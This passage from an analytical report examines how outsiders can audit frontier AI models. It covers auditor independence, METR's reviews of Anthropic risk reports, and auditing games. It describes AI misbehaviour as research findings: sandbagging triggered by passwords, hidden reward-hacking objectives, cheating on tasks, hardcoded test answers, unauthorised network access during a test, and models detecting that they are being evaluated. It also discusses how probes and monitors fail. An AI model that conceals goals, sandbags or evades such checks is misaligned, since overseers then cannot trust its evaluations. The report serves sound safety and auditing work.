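An auditor with no stake in the developer's success may still need the developer's goodwill. Casper and colleagues explain that this can lower standards because companies shop around for auditors who produce favourable reports, and auditors become less rigorous to win work, a problem familiar from credit ratings.

Anderljung and colleagues want developers to give up some control over the choice of auditor, the auditor's access and funding, the questions it studies, and the publication of its findings. Even if a charitable foundation paid all of an auditor's costs, the developer could still end the work by withdrawing access.

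Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- Auditors would avoid relying on one client for a large share of their income, and would not sell consulting to companies they audit.
- People moving between developers and auditors, in either direction, would observe a cooling-off period.
- Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for lenient terms.
- If a developer refused access without good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it.
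- At AAL-3, the money would have to come from someone other than the developer.

The rule on refusals most directly addresses the problem of goodwill, because it gives developers a reason not to withdraw access. It works only if the auditor can publish the adverse conclusion and readers take it seriously. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body that would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, modelled on the one the United States set up for financial auditors after Enron.

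Some safeguards will be hard to apply in such a small field. Other industries typically limit an audit firm's income from a single client to 10% or 15% of its annual fees. A specialist AI auditor could easily exceed that limit because there are so few frontier developers. A long cooling-off period could exclude many of the people who know these systems best, so Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees of developers work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks.

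Working inside the company can improve auditors' access but weaken their independence through social ties. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he also warns that auditors who have a desk at the company and join its Friday drinks will find it harder to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

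Auditors may also have interests and loyalties unconnected with any developer. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement strongly concerned with catastrophic AI risks. The contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, organisations that could gain work if audits became standard. AVERI, which led the paper, has less to gain. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, describes it as a kind of think tank that plans some pilot audits but does not aim to be the main auditor. These interests don't show that the proposal is wrong, but they suggest using several auditors with different backgrounds and funding, so that no single outlook shapes all the findings.

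### Questions that insiders overlook

Outsiders would be useful even if every developer were honest. Anderljung and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model has so many possible uses and behaviours that its developer is unlikely to find all the important flaws. Other teams bring different expertise and ask different questions. For example, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment while working outside OpenAI.

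Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, provided another in August 2026. Its researchers gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. According to Krywko, the effects were small on average, but when the user seemed to work at an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically. If so, a developer's staff who test a model under their own identities may see a slightly more careful version than the public does.

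Any developer could have run this experiment, and it needed no access to activations. It therefore supports the case for more investigators but provides little evidence about how much access they need. But newer models no longer write in their reasoning that they have recognised the user, as older ones sometimes did, so finding out whether they still do recognise the user may require looking at their activations.

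Government testers have also found problems that developers missed. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation identified safety issues before release, which the developers then addressed. Auditors who work with several companies can compare them and pass on methods that work at one company to others.

Outsiders add variety only if they choose their own methods. Anderljung and colleagues warn that developers can game fixed tests, as Volkswagen did when it designed cars to meet emissions limits only during official testing. They want scrutinisers to have a "searching attitude", more like scientists than conventional auditors. They also suggest having several teams compete, with rewards for exposing flaws. Such rewards would counter the incentive to report reassuring results but could encourage teams to exaggerate.

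OpenAI describes some of its outside testing as open-ended work in which teams "apply their own methods". But each assessment concerns a particular frontier capability, so a team that chooses its own methods may still be limited in which questions it can ask.

### Whether outsiders have the skill

Few people outside the leading companies have worked on the internals of a frontier model, so an independent audit might be worse than the developer's own. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role on the development team, since otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. Specialised tests can also be expensive. One outside tester told Axios that responsibly checking whether a model could exploit unpublished software flaws would mean buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

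A commentary in Fortune (2026) replies that the talent already exists at METR, Apollo, the biosecurity group SecureBio, and cybersecurity and audit firms, and that the missing piece is a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation. This is plausible for behavioural tests and reviews of company practice, which those organisations mainly do. It is less convincing for interpretability, which needs different skills.

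Still, some outside specialists exist. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including the interpretability company Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

Brundage and colleagues propose recruiting more widely by giving academics extra training and paying them to take part in audits. They also propose letting a lead auditor bring together specialists from several organisations. These measures would help more with checking findings than with discovering them, because repeating a developer's probe experiment on new examples takes much less experience with the model than working out which experiment to run.

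Developers could also lend auditors some of their expertise. After METR tested one of Anthropic's early models, the company said it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach, because getting a model to perform near its limits is difficult and most of the expertise is inside AI companies. But a developer that knows the approach in advance, or helps wherever it chooses, can influence the result. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors request specific technical help and that developers respond in good faith, so that the auditors still decide what to investigate.

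## The case for developer findings checked by outsiders

Repeating an experiment takes less experience with a model than designing the experiment, so developers could produce the findings and outsiders with access to the evidence could review, replicate or contest them.

Outside review of developer findings would keep most of the developer's advantage in access. Its staff would continue to use their own tools, training snapshots and knowledge of the model, and a reviewer would need only the material relevant to a particular claim. Review would also limit the conflict of interest. The developer would still choose what to study and write the first account, but its staff would know that someone who had seen the evidence might disagree in public. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands.

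The main example is a series of reviews by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic publishes risk reports that set out its argument about how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe, and METR assesses that argument.

### The October 2025 pilot

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 to be very low but not completely negligible. They defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They argued that the model was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. An internal team and METR both reviewed the work, which was practice for a future obligation under Anthropic's safety policy.

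For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the full report, a draft of its internal review, sample data from earlier alignment tests and some internal evidence about the model's autonomy. The public version of the report left out details about how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains models and how its models differ between generations. Unlike ordinary readers, METR could compare the two versions. It found the cuts small and justified, and confirmed that the public version marked all of them.

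METR also listed the assumptions its assessment would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. Several concerned whether training had rewarded or penalised the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought. A model that loses reward for writing about cheating may stop writing about it and go on cheating. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Asking about an assumption that the argument relied on was enough to uncover this error, even without any suspicion of bad faith.

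METR agreed that the risk was very low. It mainly objected to Anthropic's view that Opus 4 could hardly conceal a dangerous motive without reasoning in writing about how to do it. METR thought that concealing a motive, or recognising a test, might be simple enough for a model to learn as a kind of instinct. It therefore thought Anthropic had been too confident that evaluation awareness had not distorted its tests. METR raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues in an earlier draft of its review, but only 9 minor and 3 significant ones in the final version, partly because Anthropic had changed its report in response. Bowman and colleagues largely accepted the reviews but did not endorse every concern.

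Interpretability might have helped with METR's objection, because activations can show awareness that a model never writes down. But METR sorted Anthropic's public evidence into seven categories, including capability tests, alignment audits and observed behaviour, and interpretability was not one of them.

METR also had to trust Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into successive models, because it could not verify them directly. To detect misrepresentation, it asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to METR's list. It managed to interview one and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

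### The Opus 4.6 sabotage report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR again read the full text and a draft of the internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. The public version omitted five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR considered the omissions reasonable, though it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. The omitted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

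METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its two major objections were that Anthropic had weak evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities, and that Anthropic's alignment tests might not be sensitive enough because the model could recognise artificial scenarios. METR also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although its procedures differed between the two. METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

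This time, Anthropic did rely partly on interpretability to support the claim that the assessment had found no sign of dangerous, coherent goals. The other evidence came from simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use and outside testing. METR agreed that the assessment had found no sign of them, but was "uncertain" whether Opus 4.6 could have hidden such goals from it.

None of METR's itemised issues concerned the interpretability work. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 described an experiment in steering the model away from evaluation awareness, which bore directly on METR's objection. METR listed the card among its sources and recommended more study of evaluation awareness, but it did not discuss the experiment or describe running any analysis on the model's activations. METR's agreement is therefore weak evidence that the interpretability findings were correct.

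Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It later told METR in private correspondence that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

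Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but didn't use it, though METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training. METR said it wanted future agreements to let the developer remove sensitive information but not block a whole review.

### When the conclusion outran the evidence

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covered a different danger, that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model might automate research and development in some field and so lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic considered this risk very low. Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether modest improvements to the surrounding software and tools could make Opus 4.6 a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic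 reported that none of them believed the model met this threshold.

METR saw the questions, information about Anthropic's follow-up with respondents, an internal review and some results from monitoring for faster AI progress. But the public report relied substantially on unpublished evidence. Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any specific redactions, and METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have left that evidence out.

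The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50%", so someone who thought the chance was 45% gave the same answer as someone who thought it was close to zero. The heading above the question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see", which might have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic contacted the five employees who had at first given more worrying answers to clarify what they meant, but did not contact those who had given reassuring ones. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as a "no".

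METR had mentioned the same survey in its March review and stated that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. It knew enough then to criticise the survey's method, but it could not correct the result because it learned about the missing answer only later, when Anthropic told it more about the follow-up.

Anthropic's reasoning also had a gap. Even if AI could not do all of the research, it might run the experiments while people chose the direction, which could still speed up progress dramatically.

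METR judged the report's evidence inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had only the evidence in the original report. None of that evidence came from interpretability.

Later reviews varied widely in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's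 early warning threshold. More access for reviewers did not always mean that readers learned more. In METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers could see METR's main conclusions but had to trust its judgement of the evidence behind them.

### Rivals testing each other's models

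A competitor can also do the checking. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at protecting secrets in their instructions. The Claude models did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). In tests of factual accuracy, they declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, which avoided some false statements but made them less useful.

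Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved most robustly, while the other three were more willing to help with misuse, including giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Anthropic also published a comparison that favoured its competitor. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an outside summary, reports that o3 seemed better aligned than Anthropic's Opus 4 on most of the qualities tested.

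A rival developer has the necessary expertise and does not depend on the other company for fees, but it may gain customers by making that company look bad, and its tests may suit its own models. One of OpenAI's tests used prompts that human testers had devised by looking for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models, so a Claude model could do well simply by having different weaknesses. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score its results, and its test software may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage.

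Both companies relaxed some safeguards, but OpenAI tested Claude through a public interface, which does not expose activations. The exchange tested only behaviour, so it could not confirm or refute an interpretability finding. To extend it to interpretability, each company would have to let a direct competitor study its model's internals, and a developer has more commercial reason to refuse a competitor than almost any other outsider.

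### Repeating the method on an open model

Outsiders who cannot study a closed model's internals can try the developer's method on a model with downloadable weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, says in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to all such Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

If a developer claims that a deception probe catches nine in ten lies in a closed model, an outside team could train a probe the same way on an open model and vary the examples, the layer and the subject matter. The team might find that the probe detects nervous-sounding language and misses lies told calmly, which would cast doubt on the method wherever anyone used it. If the probe passed every test, the team would have good evidence that the method can work.

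But the figure of nine in ten describes the closed model, and the open model has different weights and training data. A probe that works on the open model therefore cannot show that the original developer built its own probe properly or reported the result accurately. If the probe fails on the open model, the figure could still be right, because the closed model might represent lying in a way that is easier to detect.

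The effect of a successful replication can be written as a simple calculation. Let *M* mean that the method is sound, and *C* that the claim about the closed model is true. Then

P(*C*) = P(*C* | *M*) × P(*M*) + P(*C* | not *M*) × P(not *M*).

Replicating a method on open models mainly changes the probability that the method is sound. Suppose a developer's claim about its closed model has an 80% chance of being true if the method is sound and a 30% chance if it is not. If replication raises the probability that the method is sound from 50% to 90%, the probability that the claim is true rises from 55% to 75%. In this example, more successful replications could not raise it above 80%, because the remaining doubt is about the closed model and what the developer did with it.

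### Evidence that never reaches the reviewer

METR was good at catching weak reasoning because the reasoning was written out. Missing evidence was harder to catch, and came to light when METR asked the right question, as with the pressure on the chain of thought, or when Anthropic volunteered it, as with the flawed side-task experiments. In March 2026, neither organization knew about one relevant event.

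In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had already searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three similar incidents in July, but the search had missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic came across the missed transcripts, which contained this fourth incident. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

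METR had taken some reassurance in March from the lack of major incidents in public use. Its statement was accurate because the January incident happened in testing, but METR could not consider an incident that Anthropic had not yet found. But Anthropic found the missing transcripts because an outsider was going to read them. Preparing for a review can make a developer check its own records more carefully, even if the reviewer finds nothing further.

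Selection is a more serious problem for interpretability. When Anthropic's survey proved inadequate, METR could rely instead on its own tests and on months of public use. A reviewer who can't access a closed model's activations has no comparable way to check a claim about them.

Checking the developer's calculations would not reveal selective reporting either, such as leaving out the steering directions that produced misbehaviour. A record of all the runs would help, but the developer would supply it. Letting reviewers try a few directions of their own choosing would be a better safeguard, and would take far less work than repeating the whole project.

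## How much inside access changes what an auditor finds

Several research groups have tried to measure what an auditor gains by seeing inside a model. Many use an auditing game, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another group looks for it without knowing what it is. The organisers control the auditors' access and know the flaw, so they can score the audit. Audits of ordinary frontier models can't be scored this way because nobody has a complete list of those models' flaws.

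### Four teams and a hidden objective

Later games build on *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave a language model the objective of reward hacking, or earning high marks from the system that scores its answers without necessarily doing what the user wants. They taught the model this objective partly through documents describing the behaviour, then trained it to conceal the objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

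Three of the teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, recount. The team that failed could only send the model prompts and read its replies, whereas success came with access to the weights and the training data, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

This result favours deeper access, but only one team had the restricted access, so its failure may partly reflect skill or luck. The result also doesn't show which part of the deeper access mattered. If the training data includes documents describing the flaw, an auditor who searches it may read about the flaw without looking inside the model. Other techniques need neither the weights nor the training data. Marks and colleagues introduced one called user persona sampling, in which the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead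 of its own reply. This could work because a model may have learned to conceal a flaw only when it writes as the assistant.

### Varying access, data and computing power together

Goyal and colleagues designed an experiment that separates some of these resources. Their simulated auditor is a probe that receives information from the audited model and predicts the answer to an audit question. They varied three things:

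- Access, ℓ, determines what the probe receives. At the lowest level this is only the model's output. The next level adds a measure of the model's confidence, and later levels add its hidden layers one at a time, starting near the output.
- Data, *n*, is the number of queries or transcripts.
- Computing power, *p*, is the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

They trained probes at every combination, 64 times each, and recorded the best score, *P*(ℓ, *n*, *p*). Combinations with the same score form a level curve. If one curve includes both deep access with little data and shallow access with plenty of data, more data can make up for shallower access. A better-designed probe might beat these scores, so each is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve.

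The first audit task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 0]|,

where *f*(*x*) is the prediction for person *x* and *A* marks the person's group. In the second task, the probe had to detect a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The third was to detect lies by four open language models, Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, which have between 24 and 72 billion parameters. For the last two tasks, the score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the probe ranks a random lie above a random honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

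| Task | Models audited | Deeper access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Cuts the error by 0.01–0.03 | Cuts the error by 0.04–0.10 if the probe is large enough | Cuts the error by 0.02–0.10 |
| Detect a manipulated response | 1,500 small classifiers | Raises AUROC from 0.50 by about 0.19 in total | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps, except for the smallest probes |
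| Detect a lie | Four open language models | One hidden layer adds 0.13, and each further layer at most 0.01 | Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts adds 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 |

Inside access adds little to an estimate of a model's fairness gap, because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, and the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to measure it. An auditor checking a hiring model for this kind of discrimination would therefore do better to negotiate for more queries than for access to activations.

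Access determined whether the probe could detect manipulated responses. With only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the probe did no better than guessing, however much data or computing power it had, because the false response is a real output of the model and looks normal. The model's confidence and hidden layers contain traces of the input that actually produced the response, which the probe can compare with the input the auditor sent. The layer nearest the input added about 0.05 even after the probe had seen the later ones.

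The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. Goyal and colleagues chose each substitute input so that it reversed the model's prediction with similar confidence. When they used the nearest input with the opposite prediction, the model's confidence was suspiciously low, and an auditor could detect the substitution almost perfectly from the confidence alone. A developer willing to fake outputs might fake activations too, but faking several layers consistently is harder.

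### When data can replace access

In the lie-detection task, the researchers asked each language model whether a simple statement was true and instructed it either to answer honestly or to deceive. They gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instruction.

An auditor refused access to Mistral's activations could have made up for it with ten times as many transcripts. The largest probe scored 0.849 with activations from one hidden layer and 100 transcripts. It scored 0.856 without any hidden layer, but with the model's word probabilities and 1,000 transcripts.

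On Qwen, however, more data did not make up for less access. The probe scored 0.884 with 3,000 transcripts and word probabilities, far below the 0.983 it reached with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. On average across the four models, more data did not fully replace access. An auditor of a closed model would have trouble knowing in advance whether more data would be enough, because measuring how well data replaces access requires having that access.

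These scores also depend on the auditor having examples of the right kind of lie. With full access and the most data, probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but 0.67 on other kinds. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing in one unfamiliar setting, where the model gave a wrong multiple-choice answer to a user who had stated a harmful purpose. More training data slightly lowered the average score on other kinds of lie, perhaps because the probes became too specialised.

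The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five input values each, and the lies in the third came from a benchmark, so the study doesn't establish how much access an audit of a frontier model needs. But it gives good reason to doubt that one access requirement would suit every audit.

### Models that hide their abilities

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game the UK AI Security Institute built around sandbagging, where a model conceals its true abilities during a test. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team tried to identify the sandbaggers.

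Two of the five models deliberately underperformed. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on many tasks unless its prompt began with a secret password. Oak underperformed only on cybersecurity puzzles, depending on how many spaces indented the description of its tools. The other three models didn't deliberately underperform but had unusual features. One overused double negatives, another sometimes switched languages, and the third was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so that it seemed larger.

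In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and train deception probes, but it could not fine-tune the models or use gradients. It classified only one of the five models correctly, accusing all three innocent ones and concluding that only Cedar was fit to deploy.

The probes had suggested the opposite. They gave Cedar high deception scores across many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent rise. But they also reacted to double negatives, and the probe for Oak failed the team's own checks. The team didn't trust the method enough to rely on it, so useful evidence from the activations had little effect on the verdict.

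In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. It trained models on a single correct answer to a test question and measured how much their scores improved. Cedar's score rose sharply, and the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team also withdrew its accusation against one innocent model. But it ran out of time to try the method on Oak's puzzles and lowered its suspicion of Oak, so it finished with two correct out of five. A later test showed that training on one example would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

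Permission to train the model was therefore the most helpful form of access, and a developer could offer it through an interface without revealing the activations. However, training is better at removing sandbagging than at proving it, because it sometimes also improved models that had not been sandbagging, including one that gained 10 points on a difficult science test.

The rules of the game somewhat favoured white-box methods. The red team could train its models to defeat black-box detection, but it could not train them against probes and could only add behaviours that it expected to interfere with the probes. Black-box methods did poorly and probes did better, but the black-box methods faced a harder test. In an easier trial game, where the models that were not sandbagging had no distracting behaviours, the blue team identified one of the two sandbagging models, mostly by reading transcripts,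 and had no false positives.

### An automated auditor with different tools

Auditing games with human teams are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained every model not to confess.

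The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box methods in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned the replies. The success rate rose to 58.0% with a tool that made the audited model continue plain text instead of answering in a chat, to 53.2% with user persona sampling, and to 51.6% with prefilling, where the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and lets it continue.

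White-box tools helped the auditing agent on some models and hindered it on others. They helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On these models, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the agent did three to four points worse with white-box tools than with chat alone. Steering models towards honesty was the least useful, with 22.3% success overall, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent then followed false leads.

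Sheshadri and colleagues attribute these results partly to what they call the tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool produces good evidence but the agent fails to use it. One of their models cheated on impossible coding problems by hardcoding the test answers. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. In another case the agent did use the autoencoder's evidence, and it identified a model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone. Newer agents may use such evidence better than Haiku 4.5 did, so the results partly reflect that model's ability.

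In an earlier experiment with a similar outcome, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, answered questions as if it knew the user was a woman. In two of the three settings, prefilling and user persona sampling let a small auditor model guess the secret more than 90% of the time. White-box tools also helped in those settings, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, and its activations may then contain little trace of the secret.

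These findings support ordinary black-box audits less than they seem to, because a public chat service may not let an outsider write the start of the model's answer, have the model write the user's message, or remove the chat format. Cywiński and colleagues describe sampling from a partly written user message as a non-standard form of access. An auditor would have to request it from the developer of a closed model, who could easily provide it with much less risk to trade secrets than sharing activations would pose.

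Anthropic staff contributed to both studies, and a developer has some interest in the conclusion that outsiders can audit models without access to activations. But the researchers released the models and code, so anyone with enough computing power can check the results.

### Lie detectors that read text or activations

Lie detection allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can run a text-based detector and an activation-based detector on the same conversation. The results changed considerably during 2026.

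*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, June 2026) tested four lie detectors at the UK AI Security Institute. Two were probes, one used word probabilities, and the fourth was a language model that judged the chain of thought. All four worked fairly well on models told to lie, and they tended to do better on more capable models. On 13 models that had learned through training to hide something, the balanced accuracy of the probes and the probability method fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. The chain-of-thought judge scored 0.82 on these models.

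Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favoured the judge. To confirm that the models were lying, they chose models whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. This excluded models that didn't write down their beliefs, which are the ones an auditor would most want a probe for.

In October 2026, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues) reported much better results with probes trained on 163,016 transcripts covering many kinds of falsehood. The strongest designs combined activations from several layers and many words. The researchers tested the probes on AI agents that were secretly pursuing a second task. After each step, they inserted a question asking whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't requested, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". In one set of scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7%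 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. In another, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%.

The probes' lead of one point or less would hardly justify demanding access to activations, although the probes also took far less compute to run. The stronger evidence comes from a second test, in which two models denied having the same hidden goal, one lying and the other telling the truth. The researchers removed the chain of thought, so that the transcripts had the same structure and nothing in the text revealed the lie. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

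No amount of extra data would help a detector that read only those denials, because the difference between the models isn't in the text. This is the clearest case for inside access in any of these experiments, but it is a narrow one, because an auditor who could see the chain of thought or try prefilling might have found the goal another way.

The contrast between June and October also suggests that the value of activations depends heavily on how an auditor trains the probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes on models playing characters who state falsehoods, and treats the choice of training examples as the main difference between the probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that, in an earlier benchmark, a common type of deception probe often raised false alarms on fiction and role-play.

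Independent auditors could supply much of this training material themselves. Hollinsworth and colleagues mostly used falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the same transcript, so the labels don't depend on which model is being studied. To use such a collection on a closed model, an outside team would need only the activations the model produces while processing it.

Even with good probes, the advantage of inside access can depend on the source of an error. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers models that describe images and sometimes mention things that aren't there. On one such model, white-box methods clearly outperformed black-box ones at detecting mistakes that came from the model's language habits, but the two did about equally well on mistakes that depended on the image.

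Cooney and colleagues also reran a published probe that, according to its creators, caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. They found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the share of deceptive responses caught fell to 73.2%. They could do this because the code was public. If a developer made the same mistake with a private probe on a closed model, outsiders would see only the uncorrected figure.

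### Planted flaws and innocent models

In most of these experiments, researchers planted the flaws through a short round of extra training, which may make them unusually easy to detect with access to the model's internals. In an early draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained some models almost entirely on material related to the secret. This affected the activations so strongly that white-box tools looked unrealistically effective on one kind of model. They then mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation to make the test fairer. A flaw that emerges over months of varied training might be even more diffuse.

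Planting a flaw can also make it easier to find without inside access. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports audits of 163 models with planted biases. The more readily a model's responses mentioned its bias, the more often a black-box audit succeeded, with a correlation of 0.79. The result of a contest between black-box and white-box tools therefore depends partly on how readily the models mention their biases after the organisers' training.

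It isn't always clear that researchers in auditing games planted the behaviour they intended. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that earlier studies had trained to lie, and found limited evidence that most of them believed anything different from what they said. A model that has only learned to recite a false answer may have no lie in its activations to detect, so a probe that finds nothing hasn't necessarily failed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether tools that help in these games also help with behaviour that arises naturally.

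The auditors also knew that there was probably something to find. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and Marks and colleagues' game included no sound models, so neither could measure how often an auditor reports a problem in a sound model. The sandbagging game could, and these false positives were the blue team's most common mistake.

False accusations matter more when flaws are rare. Suppose a method flags 90% of flawed models and 20% of sound ones. In a game where two models in five are flawed, the chance that a flagged model really is flawed is

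(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 75%.

If only one model in twenty were flawed, the same method would be right about 19% of the time. Auditors need unflawed models similar to the one they are examining to measure how often their methods raise false alarms. The blue team had only a much smaller model for comparison, which misled it more than once. For a closed frontier model, the closest comparisons are its own earlier versions and training snapshots, which only the developer can provide.

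## How much room interpretability leaves for a convenient result

A conflict of interest does more harm where the method leaves more to the researcher's judgement. Two people who count the layers in a model will get the same number, even if one of them owns shares in the company that built it. Two people who build a lie-detecting probe for that model may get different results, because each has to make a series of choices:

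1. Which behaviour to study. A team may count only false statements as lies, or include misleading omissions, which are harder to detect.
2. Which data to use. Lies told on instruction are easy to collect but may differ from lies that a model tells to protect a goal.
3. Which layer to read, and at which words. The probe can use one word of the answer or average over all of them.
4. Which method to use, and which simpler method to compare it with.
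5. How to label the examples. Someone has to decide whether a false answer was a lie or a mistake.
6. Where to set the threshold, the score above which an answer counts as a lie.
7. Which results to publish.

If each of the first six choices had only three reasonable options, the team could run 729 versions of the study. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) notes that results often depend on a long chain of defensible decisions like these, and that researchers rarely list them.

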